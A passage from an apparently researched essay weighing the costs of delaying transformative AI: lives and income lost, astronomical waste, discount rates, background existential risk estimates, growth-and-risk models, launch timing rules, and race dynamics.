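|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives on time | 62 | 52 | 42 | 31 | 31 | 218 |
| AI arrives a year late | 62 | 62 | 52 | 42 | 31 | 249 |

The one-year delay results in 31 million extra deaths, or about 85,000 for each day of delay. If the decline in death rates took thirty years instead of three, the extra deaths would be spread over thirty years, but the total would be the same. It would also be the same if nobody received a new treatment for a decade.

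These people would not have lived forever, so a fuller account would include the years of life they lost. Someone who would have gained 50 healthy years loses much more than someone who would have gained two. The number of deaths depends on how good medicine becomes. If everyone had the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, about 6 million people would die each year, and a year's delay would result in about 56 million additional deaths.

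There are also good reasons for a lower figure. Scientists would cure some of these diseases without transformative AI, even during a pause. Hospitals and drug companies could also keep using narrower medical AI, unless a ban covered most of the computing power they need. If ordinary research and narrower AI would achieve half of the decline on the original schedule, a year's delay would lead to about 15 million deaths instead of 31 million. If humanity postponed only irreversible steps, the number would be close to zero.

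If a total ban lasted the forty years that unaided philosophers might need for a ten-point improvement, about 1.2 billion lives would be lost, at 31 million a year. Other research would surely save some of these people over such a long period, but even half as many deaths would be hard to justify to those who would die.

A breakthrough against ageing would change this. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a launch and be less likely to die in that time than they now are in ten years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, a significant gap because it could move the best launch date by decades. Readers also asked about preserving the brains of people who die, so that a later AI might revive them. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance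 that current methods already preserve enough for this, but hardly anyone uses them.

### Lost income and the relief of poverty

A delay postpones wealth in the same way. If AI would eventually double the world's income, a year's delay would cost people about a year of their present income, however gradually the increase arrived. That might mean a smaller house for someone in a rich country, but it could mean a sick child or an education cut short for a family that can't afford clean water or school fees. How much the poor lose depends on whether the new wealth would have reached them, which governments would have to ensure.

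People gain less from extra money the more they have, which affects how much risk they should accept to get it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best duration depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people consume more.

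Suppose, for example, that people value a year of life at six times their yearly income, and an AI would either make them all ten times richer or kill them all. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their welfare, they should accept a risk of death of up to 28%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should accept no more than 13%, and even infinite wealth wouldn't justify more than about 14%.

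Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI would reduce death rates. People who are already well off gain little from buying more, but may still badly want another healthy decade. The strongest reason for people in rich countries to oppose a delay is therefore the loss of health benefits. For people in extreme poverty, the lost income could matter nearly as much.

### What else people alive today care about

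Many people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. In the comments under Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to remain understandable. Kulveit thought the paper's comparison with surgery left out the patient's own wishes, as if a planner should decide when to operate.

Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. He agreed that a wish for the world to survive needed a separate analysis. On understanding the world, he said that most people already can't explain how their devices work, and that AI might teach them.

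The mathematician Haggstrom makes a similar complaint in stronger terms in *Full speed ahead!*. Bostrom's calculation covers people alive today, including Haggstrom, but leaves out his concern for future generations. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Telling them they are confused about their real interests would be a kind of paternalism.

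Even moderate concern for the future can change the result. In the earlier case, where the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who think only of their own lifespans should wait 9.4 years and launch at a 19% risk. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait nearly 20 years, which would cut the remaining risk by about two-thirds, to about 6%.

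But this is a better argument for delaying AI to make it safe than for delaying it to resolve philosophical questions. Most parents would make sacrifices to keep their children alive. It is much less clear that they would give up years of their own lives so that people in the distant future could have the right theory of population ethics.

Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a reasonable demand for a decision that could kill everyone, but people who never agreed to a long delay can also die because of it. If consent matters, someone should ask the old and the sick whether they are willing to wait for philosophical questions to be resolved.

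He also complains that Bostrom can make a bold case for speed and then, when challenged, say he was only exploring one ethical view. Bostrom had already conceded in the comments that people might quote the paper misleadingly. But he also wrote that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each ethical theory gets votes according to how likely it is to be true.

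Other commenters thought the view deserved even less attention. One said that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments usually act on an even narrower view, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. The commenter replied that governments also plan for nuclear waste and climate change far beyond their voters' lifetimes.

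Both have a point. Governments and voters care about future people to some extent, but they rarely accept large sacrifices for them. Losing 31 million lives a year to a delay would be one of the largest sacrifices anyone has ever asked for. Someone who gives the person-affecting view even a quarter of the votes in the moral parliament would need a very strong reason to support the delay, and that reason would have to come from the interests of people who don't yet exist.

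## Lost cosmic resources and the astronomical waste argument

On an impersonal view, the interests of people who don't yet exist count both for and against delay. A delay might spare them a locked-in error, but it also means that some of them never live, because the energy of stars that could have supported them goes unused. In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost this way. He did not treat the number as a decisive objection to any delay, although it is large enough to look like one.

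### How many lives a second of delay costs

Bostrom counts the people who could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has roughly 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion. A civilisation with very advanced nanotechnology might build computers around each star and get about 10⁴² operations a second from its energy. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, and simulating a world for it to live in wouldn't add much. The number of human minds that could run at once is therefore

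10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

This estimate assumes that a simulated brain would be conscious, which many philosophers doubt. A second estimate avoids this assumption by counting only biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives.

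Bostrom meant these figures to be conservative. The astronomer Milan Cirkovic had arrived at 10⁴⁶ lives a century by assuming that a civilisation could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. The estimates also leave out nearly all of the universe, because a larger region is more likely to include parts that someone else has already settled.

Any of the inputs could be badly wrong. But even if the biological estimate is a thousand times too high, each second of delay still loses more people than are alive today.

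### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should focus on making technology safer, even though the resources lost to delay seem to favour speed above almost everything else. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use the supercluster for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of that time. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would gain about 1% of the whole future, so it would justify a delay of ten million years, or more if the civilisation could last longer.

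More generally, if the future would last T years and a delay of D years would raise the chance of reaching it from p to p + g, the delay is worthwhile when

D / T < g / (p + g).

When survival is in doubt, the same gain in its probability therefore justifies an even longer delay. If the probability of survival is 50%, raising it by one percentage point is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years.

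The same reasoning applies to locked-in philosophical errors, which can also be existential catastrophes. According to the EA Forum's entry on "astronomical waste", the term originally referred to the value lost through delay, but writers now usually use it to mean the value lost if humanity never settles space or settles it badly. Someone who wants to wait for better philosophy is accepting a small loss from delay to avoid a much larger loss of the second kind.

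### The loss as a share of what humanity could reach

A loss of 10²⁹ lives a second is enormous in absolute terms but a tiny share of the total. Ord calculates that share in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021).

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year each year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the region loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume each year. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second.

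| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | One in 5,000 |
| 10 million years | One in 500 |
| 50 million years | One in 100 |
| 100 million years | One in 50 |
| 1 billion years | One in five |
| 10 billion years | Four in five |
| 150 billion years | All but 55 galaxies |

Even the million-year reflection that MacAskill once suggested would lose only 0.02% of the galaxies.

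Stars also use up fuel before a civilisation can reach them. Ord thinks this loss may be small too. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that could collect energy from black holes would therefore lose little by missing the starlight.

A civilization might choose to delay its computation, because computers can in principle use less energy when their surroundings are colder. In 500 billion years, the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation as it would today. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned this strategy, and Ord warns that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably in such cold. But if most digital lives would take place in the distant future anyway, a delay now would lose only the lives that the permanently lost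 energy could have supported, rather than 10²⁹ lives a second.

The EA Forum entry gives a much simpler argument from Paul Christiano, with a similar result. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if it were losing much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential each year.

For his figures, Ord assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If dark energy changed so that the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies people could reach. If its density grew, the expansion would eventually tear apart even atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time. The measurements available in 2021 fitted a constant density but didn't rule out the alternatives.

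Competition from aliens would increase the loss from delay, though not by much. Suppose the nearest other civilisation is a billion light years away, and both expand at close to the speed of light. If humanity set out a year later, the border would move by half a light year, and humanity would lose about three billionths of its territory. If the aliens used that territory well, an impartial observer might not count this as a loss.

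### What would repay a year of waiting

If value is proportional to resources, a year's delay makes up for the cosmic resources it loses if it raises the value people get from each galaxy by more than one part in 5 billion. The same proportional increase in their chance of setting out at all would also be enough, as would slightly faster spacecraft. The volume people can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so raising the top speed from 50% to 51% of the speed of light would add about 6%, enough to offset a delay of roughly 300 million years.

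In the running example, the chance of lock-in is 0.5 and a serious error destroys 0.8 of the future's value. Philosophers would then make up for a year of lost galaxies if they cut the chance of a serious error by one part in two billion. The highest estimate for people working without AI or enhancement was 0.25 percentage points a year, five million times as much. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1 and a serious error destroyed 0.4 of the future's value, that estimate would still be 500,000 times the reduction needed.

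But that estimate ranged down to zero, and values could also get worse during a wait. If the chance of a serious error rose by one part in two billion each year, the total expected loss from waiting would double. Nobody can detect effects that small, so the size of the universe doesn't settle whether to wait. People with an impersonal view can, however, almost ignore the lost galaxies and concentrate on whether waiting would make the future safer and better. The EA Forum entry similarly estimates that a decade's delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe would lose a thousandth in expectation, or a million times as much.

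A temporary ban could also become permanent. If the chance of this were one in a thousand, and a permanent ban meant that humanity never settled space, the expected loss would equal that from five million years of delay. Anyone who supports a pause for the sake of future generations should therefore care a great deal about how it ends.

### Whether progress brings the end closer

This section has so far treated humanity's end as the result of physical processes, such as stars burning out. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what happens if humanity's own progress brings about its end.

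He imagines a burst of work that puts everything a year ahead of schedule, including science, wealth, institutions and moral norms. Whether this is good depends on what eventually ends humanity, even though it seems obviously good because life generally gets better over time.

Suppose humanity has five years left, with values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order. The table gives the total value in each case.

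| | The end comes on a fixed date | The end comes at a certain stage of progress |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 |
| Everything a year ahead | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 |
| Everything a year behind | 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 16 |

If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, being a year ahead replaces a year at today's level with an even better year at the end. But if humanity will destroy itself soon after inventing some terrible weapon, being a year ahead means inventing the weapon a year earlier, so people lose a year at today's level and get nothing in return.

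Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the general formulas. Let v₀ be the value of a year now and v_end the value of a year at the end. Moving everything ahead by a short time t changes the total value of the future by about

(v_end − v₀) × t if the end date is fixed, and

−v₀ × t if the end moves with progress.

A short delay has the opposite effect in both cases. Neither formula includes the length of the future, so delaying everything by a year loses no more value in a future of a billion years than in one of a million, unless the longer future also reaches a higher level of value per year.

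Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. He points out that if the last years would be ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough to make faster progress worthwhile on average. Someone who expects a civilisation spanning billions of galaxies would need only a tiny chance. For that person, delaying all progress is almost certainly a loss, but a very small one relative to the future's total value. If humanity would spend a billion years near its peak, a year's delay would lose at most about a billionth of that value.

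*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* defends faster progress on related grounds. A civilisation that destroys itself probably achieves little, because it ends early and was probably confined to a small region and badly governed. Most of the value is in futures where humanity lasts until something outside its control ends it, which are the futures where faster progress helps. According to the essay, this argument could fail if self-destruction is much more likely than those futures. If it were 15 times as likely, and those futures were only ten times as valuable as ones ending in self-destruction, people should slow down.

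This defence has another problem. In Ord's model, people who get ahead gain an extra year at the very end, so the value of getting ahead depends on how good that last year would be. Even a magnificent civilisation might have a miserable final year as its last stars went out. Bostrom's argument avoids this problem because, as Ord notes, Bostrom was thinking of a civilisation that reaches its full size sooner but declines no later than it otherwise would.

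### Why delaying AI isn't the same as delaying everything

If humanity's own inventions will kill it, delaying everything by a year gives people an extra year of life. The bottom row of the table therefore seems to support delay, but only a delay of everything, which nobody is proposing. A ban on advanced AI would leave most other science running, along with politics and moral philosophy.

That could make a delay much better than the table suggests. Ord uses the term *differential progress* for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. He thinks his argument may favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delays to science and technology. If philosophers used a pause to prevent a lasting error, they would make every later year better. Ord calls a permanent proportional improvement an enhancement. Its value grows with how long the future lasts and how good it becomes,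 so a small enhancement can outweigh a long delay.

He adds that an improvement counts in full only if it would never have happened otherwise, a condition that advocates of delay may find hard to meet. If AI-assisted philosophers would have corrected an error in 2060 anyway, a pause that led to its correction in 2040 would gain only twenty years of better decisions. The pause would gain far more if the error would otherwise have been locked in before 2060.

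A delay might also be worse than the table suggests. Speeding up progress skips a year much like this one, but estimating the effect of a delay requires an assumption about what the added year would contain. Ord assumes it would have today's level of value. If the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in the present world, another year like this one would be a loss, and people should want to move past present conditions as soon as possible.

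AI may also affect how humanity ends. It could kill everyone, or it could help people settle so many star systems that no single disaster would reach them all. Delaying AI postpones both the danger and the protection, and a model that assumes one fixed kind of ending can't represent this.

### Ethical views that change the cost

In all these calculations, a good life is equally valuable whenever someone lives it. People who discount the future reject that assumption, and discounting shrinks the astronomical numbers to almost nothing. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a trillion lives a thousand years from now count for less than one life today.

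Discounting doesn't help the case for waiting, however. It reduces the future's total value, but it raises the share lost by postponing the whole future by a year from one part in 5 billion to about 3%. In the running example, philosophers working at the highest estimated speed would raise the future's value by only about 0.14% a year, so the wait would be worthwhile only at a discount rate below about 0.14%.

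Ord rejects discounting of this kind. Economists have good reason to discount money, because future people will probably be richer and need it less, but this doesn't apply to welfare itself. He also cites experiments in which people hardly cared when a benefit arrived if it went to someone else. Bostrom thinks his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but only at a very low rate.

Other people think extra lives matter less once there are already plenty. Bostrom replies that the waste is still enormous if even one significant part of what is valuable keeps adding up as the population grows. Someone who denies this may think one flourishing galaxy is nearly as good as a billion. They have even less reason to worry about galaxies becoming unreachable, but they should still worry about philosophical errors, since a mistake could ruin the one galaxy that provides nearly all the value.

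On a person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so the 10²⁹ potential lives lost with each second of delay don't count. In 2003 Bostrom argued that people with this view still had a reason to want speed. He thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people then alive would live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, perhaps for billions of subjective years and with greatly expanded minds. Speed mattered to them as well as safety, because they could benefit only if they survived until then. This argument won't convince people who distrust small chances of enormous benefits. His 2026 models make the case for speed from life expectancy, without relying on the resources of space.

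Perhaps the most important assumption is that the future will be good. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because most people think today's lives are worth living and an advanced civilisation could surely provide at least tolerable conditions. But a civilisation able to treat its members well may not do so, especially if it doesn't recognise some of them as members. If it filled the galaxies with digital minds that suffered unnoticed, each second of delay would prevent an astronomical number of terrible lives.

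Someone with this worry might hope that a delay would let wiser people decide later whether to settle space. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* considers a similar hope, that surviving now would leave the decision to better-informed successors, and concludes that this option is worth little. Most of the expected suffering would probably come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people would today. Delaying the decision helps only if those in power afterwards still care whether settling space is right.

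## Other existential risks that continue during a delay

If people delayed transformative AI to resolve philosophical questions, they would still face nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids in the meantime. If one of these wiped them out, they would lose the future that the delay was meant to protect.

If the chance of an existential catastrophe is h in each year, the chance of suffering one within T years is

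1 − (1 − h)^T.

| Risk each year | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |

A five-year pause is fairly safe in every row of the table. Under present conditions, the risk of existential catastrophe over five hundred years could be anywhere from modest to near-certain, which is why Ord wants humanity to make existential risk small before it begins a long reflection.

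### Natural risks

Natural disasters give people almost no reason to hurry transformative AI. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the natural risk of extinction were high. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to limit how high the risk can be. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, they would have had a one in ten chance. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a one in ten chance falls to 1 in 870,000.

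This method covers hazards that nobody has discovered yet. But it might suffer from survivorship bias, since a species that died out early would have had no scientists to date its fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest one, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, because if extinction rates had been very high, most of the few species that survived to develop science would have done so quickly and would see only a short record behind them. The limits fail if science always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop, which they find implausible.

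At 1 in 870,000 a year, natural disasters would add about one chance in 22,000 of extinction during a forty-year delay.

### Risks that people create

Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, and surviving that long is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even with a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving until now. Estimates of man-made risk therefore rest mostly on judgement.

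Ord discussed his estimates from *The Precipice* in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values, and his total for all risks was 1 in 6. He read the science and then made a subjective guess, and he didn't expect the evidence in the book to compel readers to agree. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures show only the right order of magnitude.

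The AI part of Ord's total is transition risk, which people hope to reduce by waiting. If the risks are independent, removing it leaves about 7% a century, or an average of 0.08% a year. But Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't think engineered pandemics of this kind could really happen the following year, and that he expected the danger to grow as the technology matured. This average therefore probably overstates the risk during a short pause that starts soon and understates the risk in later decades.

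He also assumed that people would respond to the dangers as they became obvious. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total risk at 1 in 3.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

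The table converts these estimates into yearly averages and shows what they imply over forty years. People working without AI might need that long to reduce the chance of serious philosophical error by ten percentage points.

| Estimate | What it covers | Average each year | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Extinction from natural causes | Probably below 0.0001% | Below 0.005% |
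| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction from any cause, including AI | 0.013% | 0.5% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction from any cause, including AI | 0.08% | 3% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from causes other than AI | 0.08% | 3% |

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war, which the superforecasters gave a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They disagree far more about engineered pandemics, which the superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance. Per year, that is less than a two-hundredth of Ord's estimate. Part of the gap arises because Ord also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but that can hardly explain all of it. The superforecasters may also have thought less about pandemics than about other risks, because the Forecasting Research Institute feared spreading dangerous information and asked about pathogens only in a separate survey,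 without the usual debate.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, didn't materially change the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. Both groups may also be unrepresentative. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting. Worry about extinction is common in that movement.

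Later results haven't shown which group's forecasts to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Those underestimates are a reason to distrust their confidence about how AI will affect other risks, but they are little evidence of how likely a nuclear war is.

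People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. The format probably affects experts less, but nobody knows by how much. A yearly background risk of 0.01% to 0.1% seems defensible, and someone who takes engineered pandemics very seriously could defend a higher estimate.

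### Disasters that humanity could recover from

Killing everyone is difficult. As *Extinction of the human species* explains, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly all humans in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord wrote that scientists knew of no way for an all-out war with existing nuclear arsenals to cause extinction. He still thought nuclear risk had risen since he published *The Precipice*, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and he expected a new arms race.

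Forecasters in the tournament gave separate estimates for extinction and for catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and of extinction at 1%. The median expert put them at 20% and 6%.

Someone with an impersonal view can treat most recoverable disasters as small losses relative to the whole future. If rebuilding took a thousand years, humanity would lose about one five-millionth of the galaxies it could reach. But a nuclear war might also bring down the governments that had agreed to wait, and the survivors might have no interest in resolving the philosophical questions before building AI.

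On a person-affecting view, a disaster that kills a billion people is terrible whether or not humanity recovers. But disease is a stronger reason not to delay than these disasters are. If Ord's 0.08% a year were entirely a risk of everyone dying, it would mean about 6 million expected deaths a year, compared with 31 million for each year of delay in the earlier example, where AI-led medicine halves the death rate.

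### How much of the risk AI would remove

Other existential risks are a reason to avoid delay only to the extent that transformative AI would reduce them. If nuclear war would be just as likely with AI as without it, developing AI sooner would not protect people from war.

Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could do a lot to protect humanity by advising leaders on the consequences of their decisions, helping countries avoid war and countering new bioweapons. He also expects background risk to rise without it, as people develop other powerful technologies. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly argues that safe, powerful AI could automate many measures against other catastrophes.

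These claims are about what AI could do, but people would still have to use it that way. For example, an AI might design a perfect arms-control treaty that neither side wants to sign. A reader of *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* complained that the paper seemed to assume, without explaining why, that aligned AI would reduce all other existential risk to zero.

AI could also create new dangers. Ord worries that language models will help more people make and release engineered diseases. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people who can, the more likely it is that one of them will. AI that speeds up biological research in general could also produce new risks faster than anyone can prepare for them.

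If AI halved the existential risk from nuclear war but doubled the risk from engineered pandemics, then on Ord's figures it would remove about 0.0005 percentage points of yearly risk and add about 0.03. Background risk would then favor delay, because waiting would keep humanity safer from these threats. If AI instead removed 80% of all background risk, then on the same figures a forty-year delay would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 2.5 percentage points. The result depends mostly on pandemic risk, where the forecasters disagree most.

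If people postpone only the irreversible uses of AI, they can use it to protect against other existential risks from the start. If they instead pause before deployment, a developer might still use its system to design vaccines without releasing it to the public, but a system that isn't yet safe to deploy may not be safe to put in charge of a biology laboratory.

### If the frontier stops but existing models spread

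Governments might ban training more capable models but be unable to recall the ones people have already copied. More people would learn to use those models, for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Defenders can normally use the newest AI before most attackers get anything as capable, but during a ban that advantage would shrink as attackers catch up.

Suppose 1,000 people are able to cause an existential catastrophe and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year. The risk is then 0.01% a year, or about 0.1% over a decade. If the number of capable people doubles every two years, it reaches 32,000 after a decade, and the total risk rises to about 0.9%. But if better defences also halve each attacker's chance of success every two years, the total stays at about 0.1%.

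Many of these defences don't require transformative AI. Ord is excited about machines that read all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water from an airport, and can spot a new disease before anyone has symptoms. He also recommends cleaning the air in shared buildings with filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Both can work against unfamiliar diseases without helping attackers.

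A government that pauses AI should therefore pay for such defences at the same time. Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but Ord still found spending on protection against future pandemics disappointing in Britain and even worse in the United States.

### Whether faster growth shortens the dangerous period

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) concludes that people who care about humanity's survival should usually want technology to advance faster, partly because a richer world might be more willing to pay for safety.

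In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through each level of technology once, so its total exposure is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up across all levels. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe before it reaches safety. The chance of catastrophe is 22% if this takes fifty years and 12% if it takes twenty-five. If humanity stops halfway and stays there, catastrophe is eventually certain.

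This assumes that safety lies ahead. If every later stage is also dangerous, humanity is doomed at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk:

yearly risk = δ × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and δ is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how strongly risk responds to each. When people are poor, they need the extra consumption and accept the danger. As they get richer, another car or holiday adds little to their lives, while their future becomes more valuable and better worth protecting. Risk then rises for a while and falls, in what economists call a Kuznets curve.

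In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if two conditions hold. First, β must be greater than α, which means a society could reduce the risk by putting all its new wealth into safety and consuming no more than before. Second, each doubling of consumption must add less to people's welfare than the one before. If every doubling adds as much as the last, people never become willing to sacrifice enough consumption for safety.

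In one simulation, existential risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about twenty-five years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology for ten years at today's risk would lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 points.

The gain is small, and its relevance to AI is doubtful. Like Ord's model of progress, this one speeds up everything together, whereas a pause would hold back only AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that the result can reverse if some source of safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. In their example, the policies and tools that protect people improve this way, and accelerating technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. Moral philosophy without AI may be similar, since faster technology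 doesn't make philosophers work faster.

The model also treats danger as coming from having a technology. If the danger comes from introducing it, as with transition risk, speed may not matter, just as someone who has to play Russian roulette six times gains no safety by playing faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the effect of acceleration is ambiguous in this case, because it depends on whether trying several dangerous things at once is worse than trying them in turn.

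Finally, the government has to respond sensibly. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an earlier version objected that countries spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a problem closer to philosophical error. If AI systems run the economy and people lock in their values before anyone realises that growth is increasing the danger, nobody may take the necessary precautions.

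Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they aren't arguing against regulating risky technology, since in their model growth makes people safer largely by leading to strict regulation. They recommend well-targeted safety measures that do little damage to progress in general. A ban on bioweapons research clearly meets that standard, but it is less clear that a ban on transformative AI does, because AI might be responsible for most of the progress.

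In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth also increases safety, but above it people have to choose between growth and safety. If AI could produce a century of progress in a decade, it might well push growth past that rate.

### When to stop waiting

In 2021 Binder proposed a simple rule for balancing background risk against the danger of launching superintelligence, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote. Humanity succeeds only if it survives until the launch and the launch then goes well, so its chance of success is

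chance of surviving the wait × chance that the launch succeeds.

Another year of waiting reduces the chance of surviving until launch by the background risk, h. If safety research makes progress, waiting also raises the chance of a successful launch. People should keep waiting as long as the proportional gain in that chance is larger than h, and launch when it has fallen to h. For example, if the background risk is 0.1% a year and a year's work would raise the chance of a successful launch from 90% to 90.9%, the proportional gain is 1%, ten times the background risk, so they should wait.

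If the launch risk falls at a steady proportional rate r, the rule implies launching when that risk reaches h / (h + r). The table assumes that the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, and that a successful launch would end the background risk.

| Background risk each year | Launch when the launch risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 44 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years |
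| 0.5% | 4.5% | 7.5 years |

A higher background risk shortens the wait. Once the launch risk is low, slower safety research shortens it too. These waits are longer than most in Bostrom's models because Binder counts only humanity's survival. With the same rate of safety progress, people who care only about their own lifespans should launch once the risk falls to about 19% in Bostrom's model, or about 6% at the real death rate.

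The rule counts only survival, so it leaves out the value that better philosophy might add. It also doesn't account for who decides. A government that fears destruction by its enemies faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole, because humanity would survive many wars that the government wouldn't. If the government puts that risk at 1% a year, it should be willing to launch once the launch risk falls to about 9%, while the rest of the world would prefer to wait until it was ten times smaller. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% would then mainly lead the government to launch three years earlier, leaving everyone else in almost as much danger as they would have been without it.

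## How a delay shifts the race and what enforcing it requires

The waits calculated so far assume that somebody can choose when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom, whose models make this assumption, concedes that nobody can. Several companies and at least two governments influence the timing, and they want different dates. When one of them waits, the others may gain ground. How much they gain depends on whether a single developer, a whole country or every country stops.

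### One developer stopping

A developer that pauses alone can delay transformative AI by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If the leader is six months ahead and halts its work, a rival that continues at the same speed catches up after six months. The rival can then deploy an equally powerful system, even if the leader keeps waiting.

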